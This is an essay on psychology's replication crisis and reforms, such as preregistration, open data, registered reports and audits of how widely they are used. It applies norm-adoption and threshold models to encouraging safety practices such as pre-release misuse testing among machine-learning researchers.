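# What psychology's replication reform teaches about spreading safety norms in machine learning

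## The reform in psychology and the safety practices at issue in machine learning

From about 2011 on, psychologists found that many published findings in their discipline did not hold when other researchers repeated the studies. They called this the replication crisis. Over the next decade, a loose coalition of psychologists, journal editors, funders and students tried to change how the discipline does research, and others measured the effects. This experience is relevant to machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data. Some people in that field want certain precautions against harmful models to become routine, including among researchers who are not required to take them by law or by an employer.

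### What went wrong in psychology

In *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*, Lakens (2025) dates the start of the crisis to 2011, when an article reporting experimental support for extrasensory perception coincided with a failed attempt to repeat a high-profile finding. Several fraud cases added to the alarm. The extrasensory-perception article was in some ways more troubling than these cases, because fraud did not explain its result. Daryl Bem, who wrote it, had used methods common in the discipline, so anyone who rejected his conclusion had to wonder whether those methods had produced other false findings.

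Psychologists call the worst of these habits questionable research practices. These are choices short of fraud, such as reporting only the analyses that worked, that make false findings more likely. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs a single test for an effect that does not exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false finding. If the researcher runs twenty independent tests, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeated analyses of one dataset, such as testing with and without outliers, splitting the sample by sex, or trying a second measure of the outcome, are not independent, so the true figure is usually lower. But a reader who sees only the successful test cannot tell how many others were run.

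Honest researchers worked this way because it helped their careers. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes an academic system in which careers depended on publications, editors and reviewers preferred new findings that supported the hypothesis, and many studies that found nothing went unpublished. The psychologist Brian Nosek co-founded the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, to promote the reform. Its *Strategy for Culture Change* describes the rewarded results as novel, positive and tidy, and adds that such results are rare when researchers study things they do not yet understand.

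The reformers asked for four main things. The first was preregistration, a dated public record of a study's plan made before the researchers collect or analyse the data, so that a reader can compare what they meant to test with what they reported. The second was shared data and code, which let others check reproducibility, meaning whether the same data and code give the same result. The third was replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether its finding holds. The reformers wanted more researchers to do this and more journals to publish the outcome. The fourth was the registered report, for which a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before results exist. As Shaw, Errington and Mellor (2022) explain in *Toward Open Science*, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result, so an author no longer needs a positive result to be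 published.

The journal *Cortex* announced registered reports in 2013. In 2014 a group of laboratories called Many Labs published joint replications of influential effects, and in 2015 another collaboration reported that fewer than half of its 100 replications had succeeded. Journals and funders then began to add transparency to their rules, and by 2022 more than 300 journals offered registered reports. Korbmacher and colleagues call the episode a "credibility revolution", but they judge that a systemic transformation of science is still at an early stage.

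The replication crisis was psychology's second crisis. In the first, which Lakens places between the 1960s and the end of the 1970s, psychologists voiced many of the same worries about replication and did little about them. Critics' objections to the deception of participants did bring lasting change. They objected above all to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks on orders. Staff at the US National Institutes of Health worked to extend ethical review from medicine to the social sciences. The American Psychological Association drew up ethical principles, expecting others to impose review if it did not organise its own. Lakens grants that the review boards bring delay, bureaucracy and some evasion, but concludes that they resolved the original concern.

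The older episode may be the closer precedent for safety, since it concerned harm to people and had little to do with whether findings were true. But it is a single case, and an easier one, because a board can inspect a planned experiment for harm to its participants. Any harm from a released model comes later and falls on strangers, through uses its makers may not have foreseen.

### Safety practices and standards of evidence

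In machine learning, a safety practice is a step a researcher takes to find, report or reduce harm from a model or method. Four such steps are concrete enough to compare with psychology's reforms.

- Researchers can test a model for dangerous uses before they release it, for instance by trying to make it write malicious software or give advice on producing a toxin.
- They can report failures, such as a model that repeats private data from its training or a safeguard that a user talked his way around.
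- They can release a model in stages or restrict who may use it. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in successively larger versions over nine months.
- They can let outsiders check their safety claims, meaning published statements that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded.

All four practices take time, some delay publication, and most of the benefit goes to people the researcher will never meet. A psychologist who preregisters a study also does extra work for the benefit of others, but they are largely colleagues, who may build on the finding and who sit on hiring committees.

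Whether researchers test a model for misuse is a question of safety practice, which is separate from how good the evidence for a safety claim should be. Suppose a university group builds a model that designs proteins, tests it for misuse, and reports that it gives no useful help with toxins. A reader will want to know how many attempts the testers made, whether they set the threshold for "useful help" before they saw the results, and whether another team could run the same test. Psychologists would recognise all of these questions about evidence, and preregistration, shared code and replication apply to them with little change.

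None of those tools helps with the group's first decision, whether to run a test at all, because a researcher who never runs one has nothing to preregister. Psychology can offer its experience of changing habits there. Independent checking belongs in both categories, because inviting the checkers in is a safety practice and how rigorously they work is a question of evidence.

Earlier comparisons of the two fields focused almost entirely on evidence. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) look for machine-learning equivalents of psychology's bad habits. They compare HARKing, which is inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results, to trying many ideas on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) and publishing only the most promising. They also compare running analysis after analysis until one succeeds to searching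 over hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. They suggest that researchers declare in advance which settings they will search, report results for every reasonable setting, and submit registered reports, so that reviewers can criticize a study before anyone pays for the computing. Other teams could also try to reproduce key findings from the published paper alone, without its code, to check whether the idea works independently of the original program.

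They also suggest repeating in machine learning a survey in which 67% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing. They acknowledge that the analogy is limited, because tuning a model is often exploration, which is hard to plan in writing, and because machine learning is fundamentally an applied discipline.

*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) makes a longer comparison, drawing on hundreds of papers, and reaches a more worrying conclusion. It argues that both fields reward claims that nobody can refute. A social psychologist predicts that one group will score higher than another, without predicting by how much, and has enough freedom in the analysis to find such a difference. A machine-learning researcher reports that a new method reaches a certain accuracy on a benchmark. New data can hardly contradict that report, because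 benchmark makers rarely specify the population the benchmark represents well enough for anyone to draw a second sample.

Hullman and colleagues also doubt that openness can repair a weak study. If a psychology experiment has too much noise for the size of its effect, preregistration will not make it replicate. Open practices can even become a sign of quality that careless researchers display along with careful ones. The point readily applies to safety claims, because preregistration cannot fix a test that measures the wrong capability.

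Both works mention harm. Hullman and colleagues point to models that reinforce stereotypes and people who suffer when a deployed system fails, and Bell and Kampman point to medicine and law. Both works treat harm mainly as a reason to get the inference right. Neither discusses how to persuade a researcher to look for misuse or to hold a model back.

### What people do and what they approve of

Persuasion of that kind is an attempt to create a norm. Here, a norm is a practice that people in a group follow partly because they believe their peers follow it and expect it of them. This definition simplifies the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). On her account, people prefer to conform to a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and expect others to think that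 it ought to be followed (a normative one). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but isn't a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did.

Neither condition includes a person's own approval, and what people approve of can differ completely from what they do. In one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their peers think and may act on the misjudgement.

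The economist Thomas Schelling took his best-known example from a safety practice. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published after a stick gravely injured the Boston hockey player Teddy Green in the head. Some players thought helmets would slow them down, and some feared ridicule. One admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he went without because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. A frightening accident and sincere approval of helmets were not enough to change the behavior of Green's teammate Don Awrey. He declared that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling adds that television viewers in Boston knew he did not.

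The Center for Open Science reports that before the reform, psychology researchers almost universally endorsed transparency and self-scepticism, and many already knew how to share their data, but they doubted that anyone would reward them for it. More lectures on the value of openness would have reached people who already agreed. The right remedy in machine learning depends on whether researchers there are in the same position on, say, testing for misuse, which is an empirical question. Publishing how many researchers approve of such tests might achieve a good deal if most privately approve and wrongly believe that their peers do not, but it would achieve nothing if they think the tests are a waste of time.

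### Five levels of intervention

The Center's plan for closing the gap between approval and behaviour has five levels, which Nosek (2018) arranged as a pyramid in slides from a talk. From bottom to top, a practice has to become possible, easy, normative, rewarding and then required. In a later account, the podcast page of Issues in Science and Technology's *Open Science*, the third level is "expected" instead of "normative", which is closer to the idea of a norm.

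The base level is infrastructure. The Center runs the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers can register plans and post data. To make the practice easy, the Center connected the site to services that researchers already used, such as Dropbox and GitHub, and let them work in private until they were ready to publish. To make it normal, the Center promoted badges that journals print on articles with preregistered plans or shared data. The badges show readers that colleagues do this and that the journal values it. Registered reports reward the practice by tying publication to the question and the method. At the top level, the Center offers journals and funders the Transparency and Openness Promotion Guidelines, a menu of rules in three strengths: authors must disclose whether they shared their data, authors must share it, or someone must verify that they shared it properly.

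Testing models before release could be encouraged through a similar series of steps. Someone would have to build a shared set of tests, then make it run in an afternoon inside the software that researchers already use. Papers could carry a visible mark showing that their authors had run the tests. Prize or hiring committees could give credit for the mark, and eventually a conference could reject papers without it.

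The order matters to the Center. Shaw and colleagues call the five levels "each necessary, and none sufficient" because a rule fails without tools for obeying it, and researchers treat it as an administrative burden if their community doesn't support it. It seems safe to say that a rule needs tools, but it is harder to accept as a general law that it needs community support. The hockey players had access to helmets but no norm of wearing them, and by their own account a league rule would have been enough.

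### A simple condition for adoption

A short inequality helps to sort out this disagreement. Suppose that a researcher adopts a practice when

s·x + r > c

Here c is what the researcher gives up by following the practice, in time, money or priority, and x is the share of peers, from 0 to 1, who the researcher believes follow it. The strength of peer approval is s, so s·x grows as more colleagues seem to take part. The penalty for not following the practice is r. Rearranging gives x > (c − r)/s. The right-hand side is the tipping point, the share of peers above which adopting the practice becomes worthwhile.

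The following numbers are invented, in arbitrary units. Let c = 3, s = 10 and r = 0. The tipping point is 3/10, so researchers adopt the practice only if they believe more than 30% of their peers already do. If better tools reduce c to 2, the tipping point falls to 20%. If a journal or conference then adds a penalty of r = 1, the tipping point falls to (2 − 1)/10, or 10%.

If everyone has the same incentives and sees correctly what others do, the group has two stable states. The practice dies out if adoption is below the tipping point and spreads to everyone if adoption is above it. Schelling described people trapped in the worse of two such states, each waiting for the others to switch. They can escape if enough of them switch at once, and the new state then lasts without enforcement.

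That holds only if approval is strong enough. If s = 2, c = 3 and r = 0 (again invented figures), the tipping point would be 150% of peers, which is impossible, so the practice would collapse even if every researcher had adopted it. Schelling put such cases in a separate class, in which people need coercion, an enforceable contract or a central decision to reach the better outcome and stay there. Competition makes safety practices more likely to fall into this class, because c is high for a group that delays a release when its competitors do not.

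Because x is a belief, it can be wrong. In the first invented case, suppose that 40% of researchers test their models but don't publicize it, and their peers think only 15% do. The practice will not spread, even though it is already past its tipping point. Badges and other visible marks affect this belief.

The Center's levels fit the inequality fairly well. Infrastructure and ease reduce c, visibility raises x, and a requirement raises r. A reward has no term of its own but can be counted as a deduction from c. However, the levers can replace one another in the inequality, so once r exceeds c, everyone adopts the practice whatever their peers think. The Center would reply that a researcher who acts only to avoid a penalty does the minimum. The inequality doesn't capture this difference because it treats adoption as yes or no. A conference can make every author write a paragraph about risks,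 but an author can comply in form only, meeting the wording of the rule without thinking about risks or changing the research.

The inequality also doesn't account for researchers who would test their models even if nobody were watching, because they think it is right. It doesn't specify whether "peers" means the six people in a laboratory or the thousands at a conference, and x can be very different for the two groups.

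The inequality's largest omission is variety among people. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* surveys the family of models to which the inequality belongs and counts differences in preference among the family's defining features. Schelling's 1973 paper set these differences aside for simplicity, as the inequality does, but the sociologist Mark Granovetter built his model on them. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. The threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, so in the terms used above each researcher has their own value of (c − r)/s.

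His example is a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot ends with one broken window because nobody will join when only one person is rioting.

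The same mechanism can start a practice that nobody yet follows. In the version with identical researchers, that happens only if a large group moves together. The mechanism also makes the outcome hard to forecast. Granovetter thought threshold models were especially useful where average preferences clearly favour an action but nobody takes it. If a survey found that the typical machine-learning researcher supports testing before release, it would not show whether anyone would start testing after only one other researcher had.

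## How far research habits in psychology changed

After a decade of reform, preregistration and open data were several times more common in psychology than before, but still unusual. In 2022, about one article in fourteen had a preregistration that readers could open, and about one in seven shared its data. Surveys that ask researchers whether they have ever used these practices produce far higher numbers. Both results can be true, but the share of articles is better evidence of whether a norm exists.

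### What readers can find in published articles

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2021) measured the baseline in *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*. They drew 250 articles at random from the roughly 225,000 that the Scopus index listed under psychology for those years. They searched each one by hand for links to plans, materials, data and analysis scripts (the computer code that turns data into reported results). After excluding articles that they could not get, that were not in English or that had no data, they had 188 left for most of the counts.

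The follow-up, *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2024), used two random samples of 200 empirical articles from 2022, one from all psychology journals and one from the fifty with the highest impact factor, a measure of how often other work cites a journal's articles. Two people coded every article, and an item counted only if they could open it without writing to anyone. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals, the range of true shares that fits each sample reasonably well.

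| Available to a reader | All journals, 2014–2017 | All journals, 2022 | Prominent journals, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | 2% [1–4] | 7% [2.5–12] | 14% [8.5–19] |
| Raw data | 2% [0–3] | 14% [7–21] | 16% [9.5–24] |
| Analysis scripts | 1% [0–1] | 8.5% [4.5–13] | 14% [9.5–19] |
| Study materials | 10% [6–15] | 16% [9–24] | 19% [12–27] |
| Conflict-of-interest statement | 39% [32–45] | 76% [70–82] | 73% [67–79] |

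Open data and scripts clearly became more common. The two intervals for preregistration overlap slightly, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger than five points. Nobody drew an earlier sample of prominent journals, so the last column shows their 2022 levels but not how much they had changed. The audits also used different indexes, which may define psychology differently.

The preregistrations changed in kind as well as in number. The auditors could open only four in the baseline sample. All four were in clinical trial registries, where medicine already expected researchers to register, and none contained an analysis plan, so they would not have stopped an author from trying several analyses and reporting the best one. In effect, the baseline sample had no preregistrations of the kind the reformers meant. The auditors could open fourteen in the 2022 sample. Eight of these, from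 4% of the articles, were on the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, a similar website.

Comparing these figures with 100% would be unfair, because only 57 of the 200 articles in the field-wide sample were purely experimental and researchers disagree about how well preregistration suits other designs. But even if all fourteen preregistrations had been for experiments, they would have covered only about a quarter of those 57 articles. Authors rarely explained why they had not preregistered, and in 166 of the 200 articles they did not mention preregistration at all.

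Of the 200 articles, 93 had a statement that their data were available, but the auditors could open the data for only 28. In 57 cases the authors offered the data "upon request", usually without explaining why they had not posted them. Researchers who ask for data often don't get them. In an earlier attempt that Hardwicke and colleagues cite, researchers asked psychologists for 394 datasets and failed to obtain 62% of them. Where a journal requires only a statement about data, authors can comply by offering the data upon request, which changes very little. The few psychology journals that require authors to share the data appear to do better.

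Even the count of 28 datasets may make the field look better than it is, since the auditors checked little more than whether the files opened and contained roughly the right data. Bittermann (2025) found that data sharing in psychology had increased and that the datasets were generally easy to find, but harder to access and reuse. Preregistrations can also be inadequate. Coders read the plans behind 146 articles published in 2020 by psychologists in German-speaking countries. They looked for six things: the predicted result, the measures, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, the planned analysis and a time stamp. About half of the plans had all six. If a plan omits the exclusion rules, researchers can still look at the results before deciding whose answers to drop.

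The 2022 figures may already be too low. The psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt counted links to preregistrations in empirical articles by psychologists at universities in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg. The share of articles with such a link rose every year, from 5% in 2020 to 12% in 2023. Published articles also lag behind research habits, because a study preregistered today may take years to appear.

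Some parts of psychology are far ahead of the average. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* cites a review of 388 studies of false memory, in which data sharing reached about 75% by 2023 while preregistration stayed at 20–25%. Brohmer and Hoffmann (2025), in *The struggle to make transparency mainstream*, cite journal data in which about 40% of articles in social and personality psychology were preregistered. The field-wide preregistration rate of 7% therefore combines areas where the practice is fairly common with others where it hardly exists.

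### Having done it once

Ferguson, Littman and colleagues surveyed economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists in 2018 and again in 2020 for *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* (2023). About half the sample had published in one of their discipline's most-cited journals, and the rest were doctoral students at top-ranked North American universities. The team paid up to $100 for a response, and 53% of those they reached answered.

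Among the 782 respondents who had earned their doctorates by 2009, 87% had used at least one open practice by 2020, meaning they had posted data or code, posted study instruments such as questionnaires, or preregistered a study. The share had been 49% in 2010, judging by the years respondents gave for their first use. By 2020, 77% had posted data or code, but only 27% had ever preregistered a study. These figures pool the four disciplines. Psychologists had trailed economists and political scientists until shortly before the survey, then adopted the practices faster than researchers in the other three disciplines.

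People might exaggerate in such a survey, so the team checked a sample of the published authors' answers online. They confirmed more than 91% of the economists' answers and 75–80% of the psychologists'. The psychologists' errors did not tend toward either exaggeration or understatement.

How can 87% of researchers have used a practice when so few papers show any trace of one? Suppose that authors preregister 7% of papers, scattered at random. The chance that none of an author's 20 papers has a preregistration is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%. The chance of at least one is therefore

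1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%.

The same calculation gives about 95% for open data, using its 2022 rate of 14%. Even at the old rate of 2%, a third of such authors would have preregistered at least once. Coauthorship raises the lifetime figure further, because one preregistered study with ten authors can be the first for all ten.

Authors do not choose at random which studies to preregister. At the other extreme, if 7% of authors preregistered everything and the rest nothing, lifetime use would also be 7%. Actual behavior probably lies between these extremes, since Ferguson and colleagues found that people who had adopted a practice had usually used it in their latest project too. Their figure of 27% for preregistration is about what one would expect, although it comes from four disciplines and from a time when preregistration was rarer than in 2022.

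Lifetime use of a practice shows that researchers know how to do it and do not object to it on principle. In the adoption condition, this lowers c, the burden of a practice, because many researchers have already learned how it works. But lifetime use does not show that the practice is a norm, since a psychologist who preregistered one study in 2016 and none of the next nineteen is not acting as if colleagues expected it. The share of papers that use the practice comes much closer to measuring a norm, especially within a subfield whose members read and review one another's work.

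A practice can be common in papers without being a norm. Three quarters of articles had a conflict-of-interest statement in 2022, but Hardwicke and colleagues had already suggested that such statements are common because journals often require them. Authors might drop them if journals stopped requiring them. An audit of papers can't show whether peers expect a practice or editors enforce it, so it needs to be paired with questions about what people believe.

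Audits that rely on links in articles can also miss shared data and code. Ferguson and colleagues found that an automated search of the main repositories missed 70% of the data and code that scholars had posted, largely because scholars, especially economists, spread them over many websites. A hand search like Hardwicke's should miss less, but it would not find data that an article never mentions. This may not matter much for the growth of a norm, because colleagues who read the article will not learn of the data either.

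Anyone surveying machine-learning researchers about safety practices will have to choose between the same two questions. Asking whether they tested the last model they released for misuse would reveal more about their habits than asking whether they have ever tested one, which would probably make the field look diligent.

### What researchers believe about their colleagues

The survey also asked respondents to guess what percentage of researchers in their discipline post data or code and what percentage preregister. In every discipline, the average guess for data and code was well below the share of respondents who had ever posted any. Psychologists and political scientists also underestimated preregistration. If these guesses are wrong, x in the adoption condition is too low, and a practice could stall even after its actual adoption has passed the tipping point.

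Ferguson and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, they sampled people who publish in leading journals or study at leading universities, but asked about the whole discipline. These researchers may use open practices more than others do, in which case a lower guess about everyone else would be correct. Second, respondents reported whether they had ever used a practice but estimated how many colleagues use it now. A guess that 15% of colleagues post their data is about right when compared with the share of 2022 articles that had posted data, but looks far too low when compared with the share of psychologists who have ever posted data.

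The evidence on approval is better. Respondents said how strongly they favoured each practice and then estimated the distribution of opinion in their discipline, so the two measures are comparable and only the worry about an elite sample remains. Support was 88% for posting data or code and 58% for preregistration. Respondents underestimated this support, most of all for preregistration. This is a mild case of the pluralistic ignorance that kept the landlords in the earlier example from knowing one another's views. In the adoption condition, this underestimation lowers s, the approval a researcher expects from peers, as well as x.

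If reformers publish the true figures to correct such beliefs, their choice of figure matters a great deal. Telling psychologists that most of their colleagues approve of preregistration might well encourage them, but telling them that 7% of articles have a preregistration could discourage them if they had guessed 20%. The lifetime figure is higher, but it would mislead anyone who took it for current practice. The encouragement might not last either, since psychologists can check the claim against the articles they read.

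It is also unclear how much researchers' beliefs about their peers influence what they do. Brohmer and Hoffmann examined 379 studies in 91 doctoral theses submitted between 2018 and 2022 at two psychology departments in German-speaking countries. They chose the departments because open practices seemed well established in one and less so in the other. A representative of the local open-science initiative at the first department thought that most if not all researchers there used these practices, while a representative at the second estimated that up to half did. The use of open practices in the theses rose modestly over the five years but did not differ significantly between the departments.

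The former students were then asked what they had thought of open practices at the time, how hard they had found them to apply, and whether supervisors, colleagues and the department had encouraged them. Students' own attitudes and their confidence that they could manage the work appeared to affect use of the practices more than encouragement did. This is weak evidence against a simple model in which peers drive adoption, and in favour of making the practices easier. The survey covered only 59 of the theses, former students were recalling events from years before, and each attitude or influence was measured with a single question. A supervisor can also change a student's attitude, and in the analysis that influence would appear as an effect of the attitude.

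### Whether the findings became more reliable

Reformers wanted openness to make findings more reliable. A direct test of whether it did would be to replicate many findings from before and after the reform and compare the success rates. So far, researchers have relied mostly on indirect evidence.

In the largest such study, *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) extracted p values from 240,355 articles published between 2004 and 2024. A p value is a probability that must be below .05 (5%) for a result to count as significant. Bogdan counted how many significant values fell between .01 and .05 and called these fragile.

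If an effect does not exist, all p values are equally likely, so four fifths of the significant ones will fall between .01 and .05. If the effect exists and the study has an 80% chance of detecting it, only about 26% of the significant ones will fall in that range. Many published p values just under .05 therefore suggest small studies, selective reporting or both. Bogdan cites an earlier analysis of 103 replication attempts, in which 74% succeeded when the original p value was .005 or lower, compared with 28% when it was between .005 and .05.

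The fragile share fell from 32% before the crisis to just over 26% in 2024, and it fell in every subfield. Larger samples are a likely cause. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan reports that the median sample in social psychology was about 80 to 100 people for much of the period from 2004 to 2014 and has since grown to about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology, where participants cost more to recruit, grew by 50–100% in a decade.

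The rewards for researchers also changed, at least in part. Prominent journals used to publish somewhat weaker results than other journals, but now they mostly publish strong ones. Articles with few fragile p-values get more citations than articles with many. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities still report more fragile p-values than researchers elsewhere, and that gap has barely changed. Bogdan analyzed the words in the articles and attributes about two thirds of the gap to these researchers' preference for expensive and subtle topics, such as hormones or infants, where large samples are hard to get.

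This is good news, but it is hard to say how much of it the reformers caused. Sample sizes began to climb quickly around 2015, when reformers were calling for larger studies, but online services that supply paid participants by the hundred were also spreading and would have made samples larger anyway. The measure is also coarse. It counts every p value in the text of a results section, whether or not the article's main claim depends on it, and when Bogdan tested it on 113 replication attempts, it predicted the outcome correctly about 64% of the time. A study with strong p values can also be misinterpreted. For example, a large survey can firmly establish a correlation without showing its cause.

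In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study that seemed to give a more direct answer, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024). Its seventeen authors, including Nosek, tried out hypotheses in pilot studies, tested them again in confirmatory studies and had other teams replicate the results. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and credited what they called rigour-enhancing practices, among them large samples, preregistration and openness about methods.

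Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the design could not support that conclusion. In an early version of their critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they point out that the study was observational and had no comparison group of similar studies done without the practices. A high success rate could have come from the choice of effects, or from pilot studies that screened out weak ones.

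In their published version, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer make a more damaging charge. They say the team originally set out to learn whether merely studying a phenomenon makes its effect shrink, and had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, although the article stated that it had.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after investigating for more than seven months. The notice listed the false statements about preregistration, a lack of openness about the original hypotheses, outcomes and analyses chosen by people who already knew the data, and incomplete reporting. Preregistration is meant to expose much the same faults, and these came to light partly because the project's files were public. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes going through those files, first as a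 blogger and then as a reviewer for the journal. She could find only a handful of the preregistrations that the authors said existed for the pilot studies. She also found that the paper used "discoveries" sometimes for effects from the pilots and sometimes for effects from the confirmatory studies, which made it impossible to establish that the replication rate was high.

Hullman, the lead author of the comparison of psychology with machine learning discussed earlier, had criticised the paper before the journal approached her. She grants that it received much more scrutiny than the average sloppy article, but she thinks the retraction was right. Reviewers had warned both the authors and the journal years before that details about the pilots were missing.

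The retraction removes the most prominent evidence that rigorous methods make findings replicable, but it does not show that they fail to do so. The remaining support is indirect evidence such as Bogdan's and the general reasoning that larger samples and fewer hidden choices should make findings more replicable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports a large replication project, but it cannot settle the question because the papers it tested date from 2009 to 2018, before most of the change in habits.

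## How public failures created pressure to change

Methodologists had told psychologists for half a century that their studies were too small. In 1962 Jacob Cohen calculated that the average study in one leading journal had roughly an even chance of detecting a real, medium-sized effect. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer repeated the calculation for the journal's successor in 1989 and found no improvement.

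If half of a researcher's experiments fail even when the hypothesis is true, the researcher has good reason to recruit more participants next time, but few psychologists did. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017) argues that psychologists who were free to try several analyses could usually get a significant result from a small sample. Their studies therefore seemed to work, and they assumed that Cohen's criticism applied to other researchers. This is a reconstruction by three leaders of the reform, but it fits the facts better than the idea that psychologists were unaware of the problem, because Cohen was one of the best-known methodologists in the discipline and his readers went on running small studies.

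### Bem and Stapel

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one, participants guessed which of two on-screen curtains hid a picture, and the computer chose the location only after the guess. Participants found erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, but did no better than chance with other pictures. Eight of the nine experiments produced a significant result.

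Other researchers soon tried to repeat the experiments. FORRT's atlas entry *Feeling the future* lists eight replications, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. The journal that had published Bem rejected one of the first, by Stuart Ritchie and colleagues, because it did not publish straightforward replications, though it published a different set of failed replications in 2012. Believers could still point to pooled analyses of the published experiments, which showed a small effect. According to a later note in Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), Bem and other believers then ran a strict test with sceptics and found no evidence of an effect.

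The best-known fraud case of 2011 involved Diederik Stapel, a prominent social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Three junior researchers reported their suspicions, and the university suspended him that September. Investigating committees eventually found fraud in 55 of his publications. They also criticised the research culture around him, which made it harder for honest psychologists to condemn Stapel without changing anything in their own laboratories. The committees found, for instance, that journal reviewers had asked authors to leave out experimental conditions that had shown no effect.

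### A simulation of ordinary choices

In October 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn's *False-Positive Psychology* showed how an honest researcher could find evidence for almost anything. They simulated 15,000 random datasets for an experiment with 20 participants in each condition and no real effect. They then allowed the imaginary researcher four liberties, one at a time, and measured how far each raised the rate of false findings above the usual 5%.

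- The researcher measures two related outcomes and reports whichever is significant, or their average. This raises the rate of false findings to 9.5%.
- The researcher tests the data and, if the result is not significant, adds ten participants to each condition and tests again. The rate is 7.7%.
- The researcher tries the analysis with and without an adjustment for the participants' sex, and also checks whether the effect differs between men and women. The rate is 11.7%.
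- The researcher runs three conditions and reports any two of them, or a trend across all three. The rate is 12.6%.

The rate of false findings is much higher when a researcher combines these liberties, because the researcher can try each one on every version of the analysis that the others create. With two outcomes and the option of extra participants, the rate is 14.4%. Adding the choices about participants' sex raises it to 30.9%, and taking all four liberties raises it to 60.7%.

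The three authors also did this with real people. They played 20 students either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control tune, and reported that the Beatles song had made its listeners about a year and a half younger (p = .04). Their analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was .33. They also had not reported a third song and several other questions, or fixed the number of participants in advance. They disclosed all of this in the same article, after presenting the absurd result in the usual style.

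Simmons and colleagues also proposed a remedy, with six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers. Authors would, for example, decide beforehand when to stop collecting data, and list every measure and condition. Following these rules took little effort, since they required only disclosure. Seven years later, the same three researchers argued in *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018) that the integrity of experimental psychology also depended on shared data and materials and, above all, on preregistration.

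The 60.7% is the chance of a false finding when there is no effect and the researcher takes all four liberties. The simulation doesn't measure how often either is true, so it cannot establish that most published results are false. Readers could easily miss this limit. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) recalls that the original article shook the discipline by suggesting that most published results could be false.

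The four liberties do not fully explain Bem's results either. Suppose that he took all of them in every experiment, that the experiments were independent and that no effect existed. The chance of at least eight significant results out of nine would be

9 × 0.607⁸ × 0.393 + 0.607⁹ ≈ 8%.

With one planned test per experiment, the chance would be about one in three billion. Ordinary liberties make this practically impossible run of results moderately lucky, and a few unreported experiments or further choices in the analysis would be enough to explain the remaining luck.

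### Counting the failures

After the simulation, replications showed how much had gone wrong in published research. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers that Nosek coordinated, reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could and consulted the original researchers. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a significant result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have been significant too, but only 35 were. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications. About half of the findings from cognitive psychology replicated, as did about a quarter of those from social psychology.

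The SCORE programme, which the US defence research agency funded, extended the count to six disciplines. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports its tests of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The samples were large enough that the typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. By paper, 49% of the replications found a significant effect with the original pattern, 40% found no significant effect, and 10% found a significant effect in an opposing pattern. The median correlation was 0.25 in the originals and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, so the typical finding shrank from about 6% of the variation to 1%.

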